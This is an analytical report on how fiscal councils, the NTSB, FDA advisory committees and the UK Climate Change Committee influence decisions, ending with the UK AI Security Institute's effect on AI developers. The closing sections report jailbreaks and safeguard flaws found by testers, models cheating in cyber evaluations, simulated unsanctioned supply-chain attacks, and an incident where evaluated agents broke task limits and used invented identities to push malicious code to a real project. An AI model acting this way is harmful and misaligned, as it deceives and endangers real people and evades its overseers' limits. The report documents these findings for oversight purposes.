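Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimates the cost of policies for parliament and publishes alternatives to the finance department's forecasts. Kevin Page became the first to hold the post in March 2008. Within months he was preparing to publish, in the middle of an election campaign, the cost of Canada's military mission in Afghanistan. The office's later forecasts contradicted the government's on the deficit and the depth of the recession.

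The first resistance came from inside parliament. The law had placed the office within the Library of Parliament, and Jeffrey writes in *The Parliamentary Budget Officer Two Years Later* that the librarian, William Young, insisted that Page report to the library like any other senior executive. The Speakers of both houses agreed. In early 2009 Young set the office's budget for the coming year at $1.9 million (Canadian), about a third less than the $2.8 million promised when Page took the job. Jeffrey says that senior officials in the departments whose figures Page was challenging supported the library's position.

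Each side paid for a legal opinion. The lawyers disagreed about Page's independence, but both sides' lawyers found the law unclear about how the two officers' powers fitted together. A parliamentary committee then recommended paying the full $2.8 million, on condition that Page accept its other recommendations. One would have kept any report requested by a member of parliament confidential until that member released it. Another would have stopped the office from publishing during elections.

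The money still did not arrive. In July 2009, 129 economists published a letter supporting the office, and in November Page told a committee that parliament should close the office if it could not fund it properly. After a dispute of more than 11 months, Young requested the full amount for the next year and about $425,000 extra for the current one.

The statute did little to protect Page, since it didn't fix the budget and let the prime minister remove the officer without giving a reason. Page later told the Canadian Press that "within a year, they were trying to fire me" (paNOW, *PBO nominee Annette Ryan enters spotlight at a pivotal time*, 2026), but served the full five years. Jeffrey gives much of the credit to the office's forecasts, which often proved right within months. That record made later findings harder to dismiss and an attack on the office harder to justify. Opposition parties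 also had an interest in defending the office, especially as the government had no majority.

Getting information was a longer-lasting problem. Canadian law gave the office a right to government data, and the office had written agreements with departments on how to use it. Yet near the end of Jim Flaherty's time as finance minister, *The Flaherty era in budgeting* in Maclean's reported that departments had wholly or partly refused nearly half of its requests. The Dutch planning bureau had no such legal right when von Trapp and colleagues studied it, but ministries gave it unpublished data promptly because they regarded it as an insider. A legal right to data is therefore a poor guide to what a council receives, although an outsider that expects to annoy ministries needs one more.

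In 2017 Canada's parliament made its budget officer independent of the parliamentary library, clarified the officer's mandate and widened access to data. The OECD, which reviewed the office in 2026, called these reforms a turning point. But the office still lacks full access to detailed tax records, and in the months before the review some departments were slow to give it their plans for staff cuts.

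### An office that could not publish

The 2017 law was also weak because it gave nearly all the office's authority to one person. When Yves Giroux's seven-year term ended in September 2025, the government had not chosen a successor. It appointed Jason Jacques, a senior member of the office, for six months on an interim basis, which does not require parliament's approval.

Jacques soon described the government's finances as "stupefying" and unsustainable. The interim term ended on 2 March 2026, again with no successor in place. The next day, the Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer announced in its *Operational Update During Parliamentary Budget Officer Vacancy* (2026) that it would publish no new reports and accept no new requests. A week earlier, the OECD had ranked it first among member countries' councils for its contribution to fiscal accountability.

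Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, accused prime minister Mark Carney of trying to "muzzle" the office, but the evidence for that is weak. Giroux's term had also ended without a permanent replacement, before Jacques had said anything to annoy the government, so poor planning is at least as good an explanation. Jacques also expressed regret for the word "stupefying" and later judged the government's plans sustainable in the long run. Page, however, thought the remark had disqualified Jacques from the permanent job. The effect was the same whatever the motive, because a government could silence the office by not appointing anyone.

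The House of Commons approved Annette Ryan, a long-serving public servant, as Parliamentary Budget Officer by 164 votes to 153, with the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois against, according to Narcity's *MPs approve Annette Ryan as next PBO*. The narrow vote along party lines was a poor start, because the office needs every party's trust. Ryan took over on 22 April, after seven weeks when the office could not publish.

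Canada's office has survived two serious threats and does not seem to have become more cautious. In June 2026 it gave the government less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping one of its main fiscal promises, to shrink the deficit every year as a share of the economy (Lord, 2026, *Budget watchdog forecasts deeper deficits than Ottawa projected in spring update*). In September it called the government's definitions of certain kinds of spending inconsistent (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Definitions in Ottawa's budget framework are inconsistent*).

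The OECD recommended that Parliament change the law to require timely appointments, give interim officers cross-party backing and abolish second terms. The case against second terms is that an officer who wants one may soften the office's analysis, as BNN Bloomberg's *OECD criticizes Ottawa over 'persistent delays' in appointing new budget officer* (2026) explains. Jacques commissioned the review on the first day of the interim term, so the office had some interest in its conclusions, but the gap in March showed that the concern about appointments was justified.

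Critics sometimes object to the quality of a council's work without trying to silence it. Lewis (2026), in *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal*, criticised the office for errors in its carbon pricing analysis and for appearing too confident in its work. Rules that protect a council from ministers also make its mistakes harder to correct, which is one reason the OECD recommends regular outside reviews.

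### Britain's missing forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) writes the UK's official economic and fiscal forecasts. In 2022 it was among the best-protected fiscal councils in the world. It was a separate legal body with funding fixed for several years, and the government needed a parliamentary committee's consent to dismiss its leaders.

None of this helped in September 2022, when Kwasi Kwarteng, the new chancellor, wanted to announce tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. The OBR offered to prepare a forecast, but the law let the chancellor decide whether to commission one, and Kwarteng went ahead without it. The government did not have to attack the OBR because it could avoid receiving its advice.

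The pound fell to a record low against the dollar and the government's borrowing costs jumped. The Bank of England had to buy government bonds to stop a crisis among pension funds. Within a month the government had abandoned most of the tax cuts, Kwarteng had been sacked, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, had announced her resignation.

The lack of a forecast from the fiscal council probably added to investors' doubts, but there were other reasons for the panic. The tax cuts were large and the government had not explained how it would pay for them, interest rates were rising around the world, and many pension funds had made bets that forced them to sell bonds as prices fell. A critical forecast on the same day might have caused a similar panic. It might also have led Kwarteng to propose less in the first place, which would have been a more useful kind of influence.

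The Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which a Labour government passed soon after taking office, closed the gap that Kwarteng had used. Before ministers announce measures worth more than a set share of GDP (currently 1 per cent), the Treasury must ask the OBR to assess them. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must produce an assessment anyway. Temporary emergency measures are exempt. Ministers can still ignore the assessment, so the OBR remains advisory.

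The Act is a government measure, the fifth level of influence, but the turmoil of 2022 and a change of government did more to bring it about than any OBR report. Its effect is also hard to isolate. If no chancellor tries to avoid a forecast in the next few years, the reason may be the Act or the memory of what happened to Kwarteng. A future majority could repeal the Act with an ordinary vote, but that would take time and attract attention, whereas Kwarteng avoided a forecast just by declining the offer of one.

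### Carrying on without a chair

In November 2025 the OBR accidentally published its budget document before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began her budget speech. An investigation found that the problem went beyond one person's mistake, and Treasury minister James Murray spoke of "systemic issues" (Markson, 2026, *HMT launches search for next OBR chair*). Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned in December, a few months after starting a second five-year term with Reeves's support.

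The OBR had also just published a timeline of its forecasts, which opposition politicians used to accuse Reeves of exaggerating the shortfall in the public finances. This strained relations with the Treasury, but the leak alone was serious enough to explain the resignation. Secure tenure can't protect the head of a council who loses control of sensitive information. AI evaluators run a similar risk because they hold details of unreleased models and working attacks on them.

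The chair was still vacant in the spring, but the OBR produced its forecast on time because the other two members of its three-person leadership committee carried on. According to the UK Parliament record of a 2026 hearing, the MP John Grady asked whether this was lawful, since the statute says that the office is to consist of a chair and others. The Treasury answered that two members were enough. The legal question had little practical effect because the work continued, whereas a similar vacancy had stopped Canada's office from taking on new work.

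Reeves nominated the economist Jonathan Haskel in June 2026, six months after the resignation. The Treasury Committee, whose consent was required, approved him on 16 July but complained that the Treasury had been slow and then expected the committee to hurry. Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes the committee's warning that a future committee could "ignore any Treasury request for speed". A committee has less power to refuse a candidate if a refusal would leave a council without a chair for the next budget.

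Shared leadership can also stall an institution. The membership of Belgium's High Council of Finance must balance parties, regions and languages. After regional elections in 2004, the parties could not agree on whom to appoint, and the council's work stopped for two years, although no government had set out to punish it. Von Trapp and colleagues point out that nobody could threaten the council with budget cuts, because it had almost no spending of its own.

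### Survival without much law

Sweden's Fiscal Policy Council has survived pressure with weaker legal protection than its counterparts in Canada or Britain. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues name Sweden and Canada as countries where politicians cut or threatened a council's budget after a conflict. When von Trapp and colleagues described the Swedish council, the law neither clearly set out how the government could dismiss its members nor guaranteed it access to information. The council then had five or fewer staff and a budget below €1 million. In 2020 it still had five staff and a budget of about $900,000.

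The Swedish council's members were mostly academics who served part-time. People with university posts lose little if a minister cuts a council's budget, and they can publish the same criticism elsewhere. This may be why the pressure did not work, although Sweden's general respect for independent expertise could explain it too.

These cases show how legal protection can fail, but they are too biased a sample to show how often it does. Researchers and journalists notice a council that loses its staff or falls silent for seven weeks. They are much less likely to notice one that removes a harsh paragraph before publication because its funding is due for renewal, or one whose government never considered interfering. OECD countries had about 40 fiscal councils at the end of 2021, and most of them do not appear in such histories.

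### What the OECD index measures

A broader comparison has to cover councils whether or not they have been in trouble. In 2014 the OECD adopted 22 principles for fiscal councils, covering such matters as appointments, resources, access to information and communication. Two of its analysts, Lisa von Trapp and Scherie Nicol, later used them to build an independence index. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues updated it with data from 2020. It has four parts, or "pillars", each with four elements:

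| Pillar | Elements |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Appointment on merit; a defined term; more than one branch of government involved in appointments; paid leaders |
| Law and finance | A basis in high-ranking law; a separate budget line; funding fixed for several years; control over recruitment within the budget |
| Operations | Policy recommendations; freedom to set its own work programme; full-time leaders; its own website |
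| Information and transparency | Published operating documents; published reports; published methods; legal tools to obtain information |

A council's score for each pillar is the average of its elements, and the four pillars count equally. Each element makes up a sixteenth of the total, so having a website counts as much as having several years' guaranteed funding. Hungary's experience is a strong reason to give funding more weight, but the cross-country regressions could not rank design features, so there is no good statistical basis for other weights.

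Only 14 per cent of councils had multi-year funding guaranteed by law, 54 per cent had a guaranteed separate budget line and 41 per cent could recruit freely within their budgets. A separate line makes cuts visible to parliament and the press, whereas a ministry can hide cuts to a council funded from its own accounts. Multi-year funding also prevents a government from cutting next year's budget in response to this year's report. When Ireland created its council, it went further by setting the funding in law outside the annual budget process, so a government would have to pass new legislation to withdraw it.

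Full-time leadership matters for more practical reasons. Chile's council had five part-time members, paid per session for up to six sessions a month. They had to approve everything the staff produced, which created bottlenecks and left some important subjects without analysis. A full-time head has more time to speak to parliament and the press, but also depends more on the job than a Swedish professor does.

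The index can also give a body credit for its host institution's independence. Lithuania's budget monitoring department scores well on operations because it is part of a highly independent audit office, but Caldera Sánchez and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily make it independent as a fiscal council. The leadership pillar also doesn't cover what happens when a leader's term ends with no successor, the problem that stopped Canada's office from publishing.

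Caldera Sánchez and colleagues also compared independence at what the OECD calls "pinch points", the moments when politicians have the best opportunity to interfere with a council. An early one is the drafting of the council's founding law. Later ones come when a working council has to get its findings to parliament and the public. Average scores fell from the earlier points to the later ones. One reason may be that a council has to keep defending its independence in practice even after the country has got the law right.

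### Reading the Northern Ireland bill

The same principles can help find weaknesses in a law before a conflict exposes them. Northern Ireland already had a fiscal council when its Assembly considered a bill to give the council a legal basis. In 2025 the OECD's *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill* compared the bill with the 22 principles and found it well aligned with 10, partly aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven. The remaining principle, on support across the political spectrum, did not apply to the wording of a law.

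The total of ten out of 21 does not show the pattern in the results. Suppose the council reports that the Department of Finance has based its budget on savings it will never make. The table lists what an annoyed department could try in response.

| The department's response | What the bill provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the report | The council chooses its own work and must publish its reports | Little |
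| Withhold data | A legal right to government information | A procedure for taking a refusal to a higher authority |
| Squeeze the budget | The council's costs sit within the department's own spending estimates | A separate budget line |
| Obstruct hiring | The council can employ staff, but the department approves their terms | Full control over staffing |
| Choose a compliant chair | The department appoints members; the bill covers terms and dismissal | Criteria of merit, and approval of each candidate by a second body |

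The bill protects the report the council has already written. It gives much weaker protection to the money and people needed for the next one, and both depend on the department whose figures the council checks. A separate budget line and a second body to approve appointments would therefore do more for the council's independence than improving several of the other principles, even though budget and appointments each count as only one item in the total.

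UK AISI would do worse on the same reading, because ministers control its budget and senior appointments and it tests models only by consent. CAISSI, the US centre formerly called CAISI, also depends on consent and has already lost a director. Changing the law could take years, but either government could now authorize a named deputy to keep testing and publishing whenever the top post is empty. A similar provision in Canadian law would have kept the budget office open in March 2026.

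## Advisory bodies in transport, medicine and climate policy

Companies and regulators often follow advice that they are free to refuse. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) advises both, while the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advise the agency itself, which can keep a drug off the market. Both have acceptance rates above 80 per cent, though these rates are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. The UK's Climate Change Committee, like a fiscal council, advises a government, which has to respond but can do so vaguely.

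An advisory body's audience matters because it determines what following the advice involves. A manufacturer can rewrite its own maintenance manual, but a regulator that wants the same change across an industry usually has to write a rule and justify the cost, and a government may have to find money or pass a law.

### Recommendations after a crash

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot order anyone to act on its findings, so it sends recommendations to those who could prevent similar accidents. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967.

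Under the US Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommendation addressed to the department. The answer must state whether the Secretary intends to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it, with a timetable for anything adopted and reasons for anything refused. The NTSB must publish the exchange. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires the department's agencies to send regular updates. Section 1135 does not impose the same duty on firms. Spain's finance ministry did not have to choose between adopting and refusing in this way when its fiscal council asked for a corrective plan.

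Agencies can still be evasive. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives both sides' reasons for seven recommendations that the NTSB closed that year after judging the agency's response unacceptable. Six were addressed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and one to the Coast Guard. In six of the seven cases, the agency argued that it had already done enough. For example, when the NTSB asked the FAA to bring all commercial air tours in powered aircraft under one set of standards, the FAA defended its interpretation of "aerial work" and pointed to a new rule on safety management. It gave almost the same answer to a separate recommendation about guidance for inspectors.

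But these answers did not count as compliance, because the NTSB decides whether a response is acceptable, as its *Status Explanation* sets out. A recipient therefore cannot improve its record by declaring success, but the NTSB also ends up grading the results of its own advice.

### Firms and agencies

The 2025 figures suggest that agencies refuse more often than other recipients.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptable share |
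|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 84% |
| Everyone else | 77 | 5 | 94% |
| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% |

"Everyone else" includes states and trade associations, so 94 per cent is not a rate for firms alone. The gap also depends on only 12 refusals, and the NTSB's website lists different totals for the year, 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable. Older figures show hardly any gap. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 82.2 per cent for all recipients at the end of 2008. The Transportation Department's rate was 81.7 per cent in NTSB figures from about the same time.

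Closed cases also understate how often agencies resist. At the end of 2025, another 197 recommendations to the same agencies were still open with replies that the NTSB considered unacceptable. Of these, 62 were addressed to the highway safety agency and 60 to the FAA.

Individual cases show most clearly what a firm can do quickly. In 2022 a seaplane crashed in Washington state, killing all ten people aboard, after part of its tail control came unscrewed because a lock ring was missing. The NTSB sent three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, which changed its manual to require a new ring at every repair, clarified the assembly steps and warned operators about unapproved seals. This is an example of the second level of influence, in which the firm repairs a fault.

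Some firms act before they receive a recommendation. After a crane wire snapped and dropped part of a wind turbine onto a ship's deck in Houston, the ship's manager began replacing such wires every five years. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, a category that includes such changes. The acceptance rate for recommendations leaves these actions out, although some firms would presumably have taken them without an investigation.

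Regulators have a harder job than the bodies that advise them. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined 25 years of aviation recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), of which 1,396 out of 1,752 went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Nearly a quarter of those ended with a response judged unacceptable or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The word "cost" appeared in the correspondence on 90 recommendations where the NTSB found the FAA's response unacceptable. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, said the agency's rules have to pass a cost-benefit analysis, whereas the NTSB can recommend whatever it sees fit.

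This suggests that advice meets more resistance when it is expensive to follow, but the word "cost" may be just as common in letters about advice the FAA accepted. The FAA also turns down advice that is cheap to follow. One of its six refusals in 2025 was of a request to notify inspectors about an accident and remind them of existing guidance on airlines in upheaval. The FAA relied on a staff bulletin it had sent out before the NTSB made the recommendation.

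Even a highly visible disaster does not guarantee action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Transportation Secretary acted immediately on urgent recommendations that March. The full investigation led to 50 recommendations in January 2026, but six months later the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps. The House and Senate had not reconciled their competing bills, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

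### A vote before a drug goes on sale

An FDA advisory committee consists mostly of outside medical and scientific experts. The FDA may ask it whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the committee usually votes in public. The vote is not binding, but the committee is advising the agency whose approval the company needs before it can sell the drug.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 advisory committee meetings between 2010 and 2021. The FDA acted in line with the vote in 262 (88 per cent) of the 298 cases where votes and decisions could be compared. For first approvals of new drugs, agreement depended on the direction of the vote and on how long after it the researchers checked the FDA's decision.

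| Outcome | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable vote, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Unfavourable vote, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column, which excludes eight votes that committees later repeated, shows that the FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. Their median wait was 700 days, compared with 74 days for approved drugs that had received a favourable vote. An unfavourable vote was therefore often followed by a later release rather than a cancelled one.

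Better evidence may have arrived before a late approval, so the approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the FDA seldom asked a committee to judge that evidence, and only eight drugs received a second vote. The six of these that had lost the first vote all won the second.

The waiting time also explains why earlier research appears to contradict Daval and colleagues, who found the FDA more lenient than its advisory committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. It found that the FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22 per cent of cases and was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those. That study followed each case for only a year. After one year, the FDA had also been stricter in 22 of the 30 disagreements over first approvals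 that Daval and colleagues recorded. By November 2022, it had been more lenient in 20 of the remaining 25.

The FDA also decides when to ask for advice, and it came to ask much less often, though it followed the advice it received at about the same rate as before. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite a separate finding that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2021.

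The choice of members matters too. In July 2026 an FDA committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, a type of unapproved drug popular with followers of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, despite little substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The committee included experts who promote such products (Perrone 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). If the FDA follows the vote, the decision will count as agreement with its advisers.

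### Answering the Climate Change Committee

The UK's Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament rather than to a regulator. Under section 36 of the Climate Change Act, it must say every year whether the country is likely to meet its legal limits on emissions. Section 37 requires the minister to lay before Parliament a response to the committee's points, normally by 15 October. This duty resembles comply-or-explain rules for fiscal councils, but the minister does not have to give a decision on each recommendation.

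The minister can extend the deadline by an order that stands unless Parliament votes it down. *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) moved that year's date to 31 October. Other replies came much later than the standard date. The UK government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) appeared at the end of March 2023. In *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament*, Miliband (2024) sent the reply to a Lords committee on 17 December 2024, five months after a change of government. A two-month delay may matter little to a target for 2050, but a developer could release an AI model in that time.

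The government may reply to the Committee on Climate Change on time and still promise little. In 2019 it published its responses on 15 October (Hansard, 2019). The committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, said the same day that the government had "a plan for a plan" to reduce emissions, according to *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (Committee on Climate Change, 2019). He also said the government was still relying on more research and guidance "instead of action" to prepare for a hotter climate. The committee is hardly a neutral judge of how ministers treat its advice, and this is its verdict on a single year. But the law requires it to return to the subject every year, so ministers know it will check on their promises.

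### Who replies, who can block and what people can see

| Advice | Who must reply | Who can block | How visible the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB to firms | The 90-day duty does not cover firms | The firm's regulator | High, because the accident has already happened |
| NTSB to transport regulators | The Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | The regulators, within their legal powers | High |
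| FDA committees to the FDA | The FDA, by deciding on the drug | The FDA | Partial, because trials reveal some harms before sale |
| Climate Change Committee to the government | The minister, normally by 15 October | Parliament, though the government usually has a majority there | Low, because the harm is gradual and spread across the world |

Firms seem to follow the NTSB's recommendations at least as readily as agencies do, although only agencies have a deadline for replying. A duty to reply is therefore probably not needed to get a firm to fix a specific fault. The duty may still be useful for agencies, because the NTSB often asks them to change a rule, which is a different kind of request from the manual changes it often asks of firms.

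An AI developer that learns of a jailbreak is in much the same position as De Havilland Canada was with its lock rings. It can repair the fault itself, and the repair may cost little. A warning that a model is unfit for release is more like an unfavourable vote by an FDA advisory committee, except that the developer usually makes the decision instead of a regulator. The evaluator then has to persuade the company that would lose money by waiting, and has to do so before any accident has provided evidence of the danger.

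### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

An adviser can raise its acceptance rate by recommending easier changes. If recipients accept 95 per cent of easy recommendations and 20 per cent of hard ones, a cautious adviser that makes 90 easy recommendations and 10 hard ones has an acceptance rate of 87.5 per cent. A bolder adviser that makes 50 of each has a rate of 57.5 per cent, but it obtains ten hard changes while the cautious one obtains two. If recipients would have made most of the easy changes anyway, the bolder adviser probably has more influence.

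The FDA's rate is also hard to interpret because some agreement would occur even if votes and decisions were unrelated. In the longer comparison, committees favoured 71 per cent of the new drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78 per cent, so unrelated decisions would agree about 62 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 88 per cent, which shows a real connection, though part of it may arise because the FDA and its advisers look at the same trials. Daval and colleagues accept that committ votes may persuade the FDA, predict what it already intended to do, or reflect how it organised the committees.

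These percentages also depend on which recommendations are counted. In the older NTSB figures, the Transportation Department's 81.7 per cent includes open recommendations with a promising reply and excludes 526 that the NTSB had reconsidered, replaced or found no longer applicable. Of all 6,640 recommendations to the department, 67 per cent had led to completed action that the NTSB accepted.

Delays can also grow while the rate stays stable. The NTSB's overall rate stayed within half a point of 82 per cent from 1999 to 2008. The journalism project News21 found that the average time to carry out a recommendation rose from 3.4 to 5.4 years over roughly the same period.

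An AI evaluator could make its record more informative by noting, before the developer replies, how burdensome each recommendation would be and whether the developer had already planned the change. The strongest evidence of influence would be burdensome changes that the developer first opposed and later made.

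## The UK AI Security Institute's effect on developers

Developers have repaired faults in their safeguards because UK AISI found them. There is no public evidence that any developer has delayed, narrowed or cancelled a release on the institute's advice.

The institute, which is part of a ministry, can test a model before release only with the developer's consent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament in April that the institute had tested more than 30 models. Narayan described its work with companies as assessing safeguards and suggesting mitigations. Like the NTSB, the institute recommends fixes, and it does not publicly rule on whether a model is fit for release.

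### Faults that developers repaired

The best evidence of the institute's effect on developers comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which in September 2025 each described faults that British and American government testers had found in their systems.

OpenAI wrote that UK AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and that it used the reports to strengthen them. CAISI, the US centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

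Anthropic gave both governments' testers repeated access to its safeguards during their development. Some of the weaknesses they found were specific ways to disguise a forbidden request. Another was a universal jailbreak, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because blocking that attack alone would have left similar ones open.

In all of these cases the developers repaired faults, which is the second level of influence. Both companies stood to gain from publishing the accounts, since cooperating with governments makes a developer look responsible. But they also had to admit specific weaknesses in their products, which makes the accounts more believable than a general statement of thanks.

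It is less clear whether the companies would have found the same faults without government testers, since they have their own. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one day, which suggests that it had not known about them, because it is unlikely to have left such easily fixed flaws open. However, the credit for finding those flaws goes to the US centre. There is no similar evidence for the British reports on biological safeguards.

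The repairs have not made safeguards secure. In the UK government's press release launching the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan spoke of finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used". But the report found vulnerabilities in every system and that protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Two months after the launch, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The testers were improving along with the safeguards, so a count of the remaining faults would understate what earlier repairs achieved.

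### What the system cards include

By mid-2026 developers were also including the institute's findings in their system cards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. (Fable is Anthropic's model for general release, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to approved users.)

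Adding a finding to the card changes a document, which is the first level of influence. Customers and regulators can then learn about a fault, but the developer writes the card and decides what to include. The lack of American findings doesn't prove that the US centre found nothing, since it may have reported only to officials or privately to the companies. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

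The institute publishes some evaluations itself, so it does not depend entirely on system cards. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, so its customers waited 25 days for the institute's account, though the company may have heard about the problem earlier.

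### No known effect on a release

The closest thing to a delayed release in 2026 was a White House request. In June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. UK AISI had found faults in the same model, so its work could have contributed to American concerns, but none of these reports connects the two.

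Although no delays are known, some may have occurred. If a developer postponed a launch by three days to fix a jailbreak, outsiders would probably never hear of it. A developer that fixes a fault in time also has no reason to delay. But across more than 30 models, a pattern of long delays on the institute's advice would be hard to hide.

| Level of influence | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|
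| A changed document | System cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list the institute's findings |
| A repaired fault | OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened safeguards after British and American government tests |
| A changed date or scope of release | No known case |
| A cancelled release | No known case |
| A government measure | The institute advises on standards, but no measure is clearly its work |

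The institute is well connected within government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across the UK government than the US centre had in Washington. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. The institute expects to play a key role in that work, and hopes the practices it develops with companies will later inform formal standards. These are still plans, as are the proposals for British legislation.

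### Seventeen days

The 2026 dispute over access followed a US export ban in June that temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 1 September Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). OpenAI was still cooperating then, and Jones reports that the institute tested Astra the same week.

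On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to ensure American systems were secure first. A senior official said that these were "American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request the next day.

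The request reportedly covered the models launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If so, the companies had already launched these models when the public learned that British testers might not have seen them.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account of the story, to which neither company had immediately responded. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Access was probably lost for longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. When the reversal was reported, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. The reversal only removed an objection, so each developer still had to decide whether to share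 its next model.

The developers' own government, the United States, intervened in UK AISI's voluntary access to models, although an obvious worry about such access is that a developer will withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. UK AISI had agreements with companies and, since April 2024, one with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, but none of these agreements bound the White House.

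Anthropic appears to have followed the White House's request, although it was also non-binding. Three months earlier the administration had shut foreign users out of Anthropic's models, so the company had reason to expect that refusing would hurt it. UK AISI's advice has no comparable threat behind it.

A British law could solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require developers to submit models before selling them in the UK, but it cannot lift an American export ban. A company that could not comply with both might leave the British market. If UK AISI had no early access to the September models, it could measure the value of early access by testing them now and counting the faults it would have reported before release.

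### An evaluation that reached real people

UK AISI was already dealing with a serious failure of its own when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. In July 2026 the institute ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, in which AI agents had tasks such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models.

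In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade one of the project's maintainers to approve it. A maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided thanks to human vigilance.

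The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also broke out of the task's limits when the instructions were correct. The evaluation had no purpose-built live monitoring. The institute also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It had reason to reconsider that access after publishing a finding on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations.

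The institute's procedures did catch the problem, as it said, but only through general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute published its report a week later and paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

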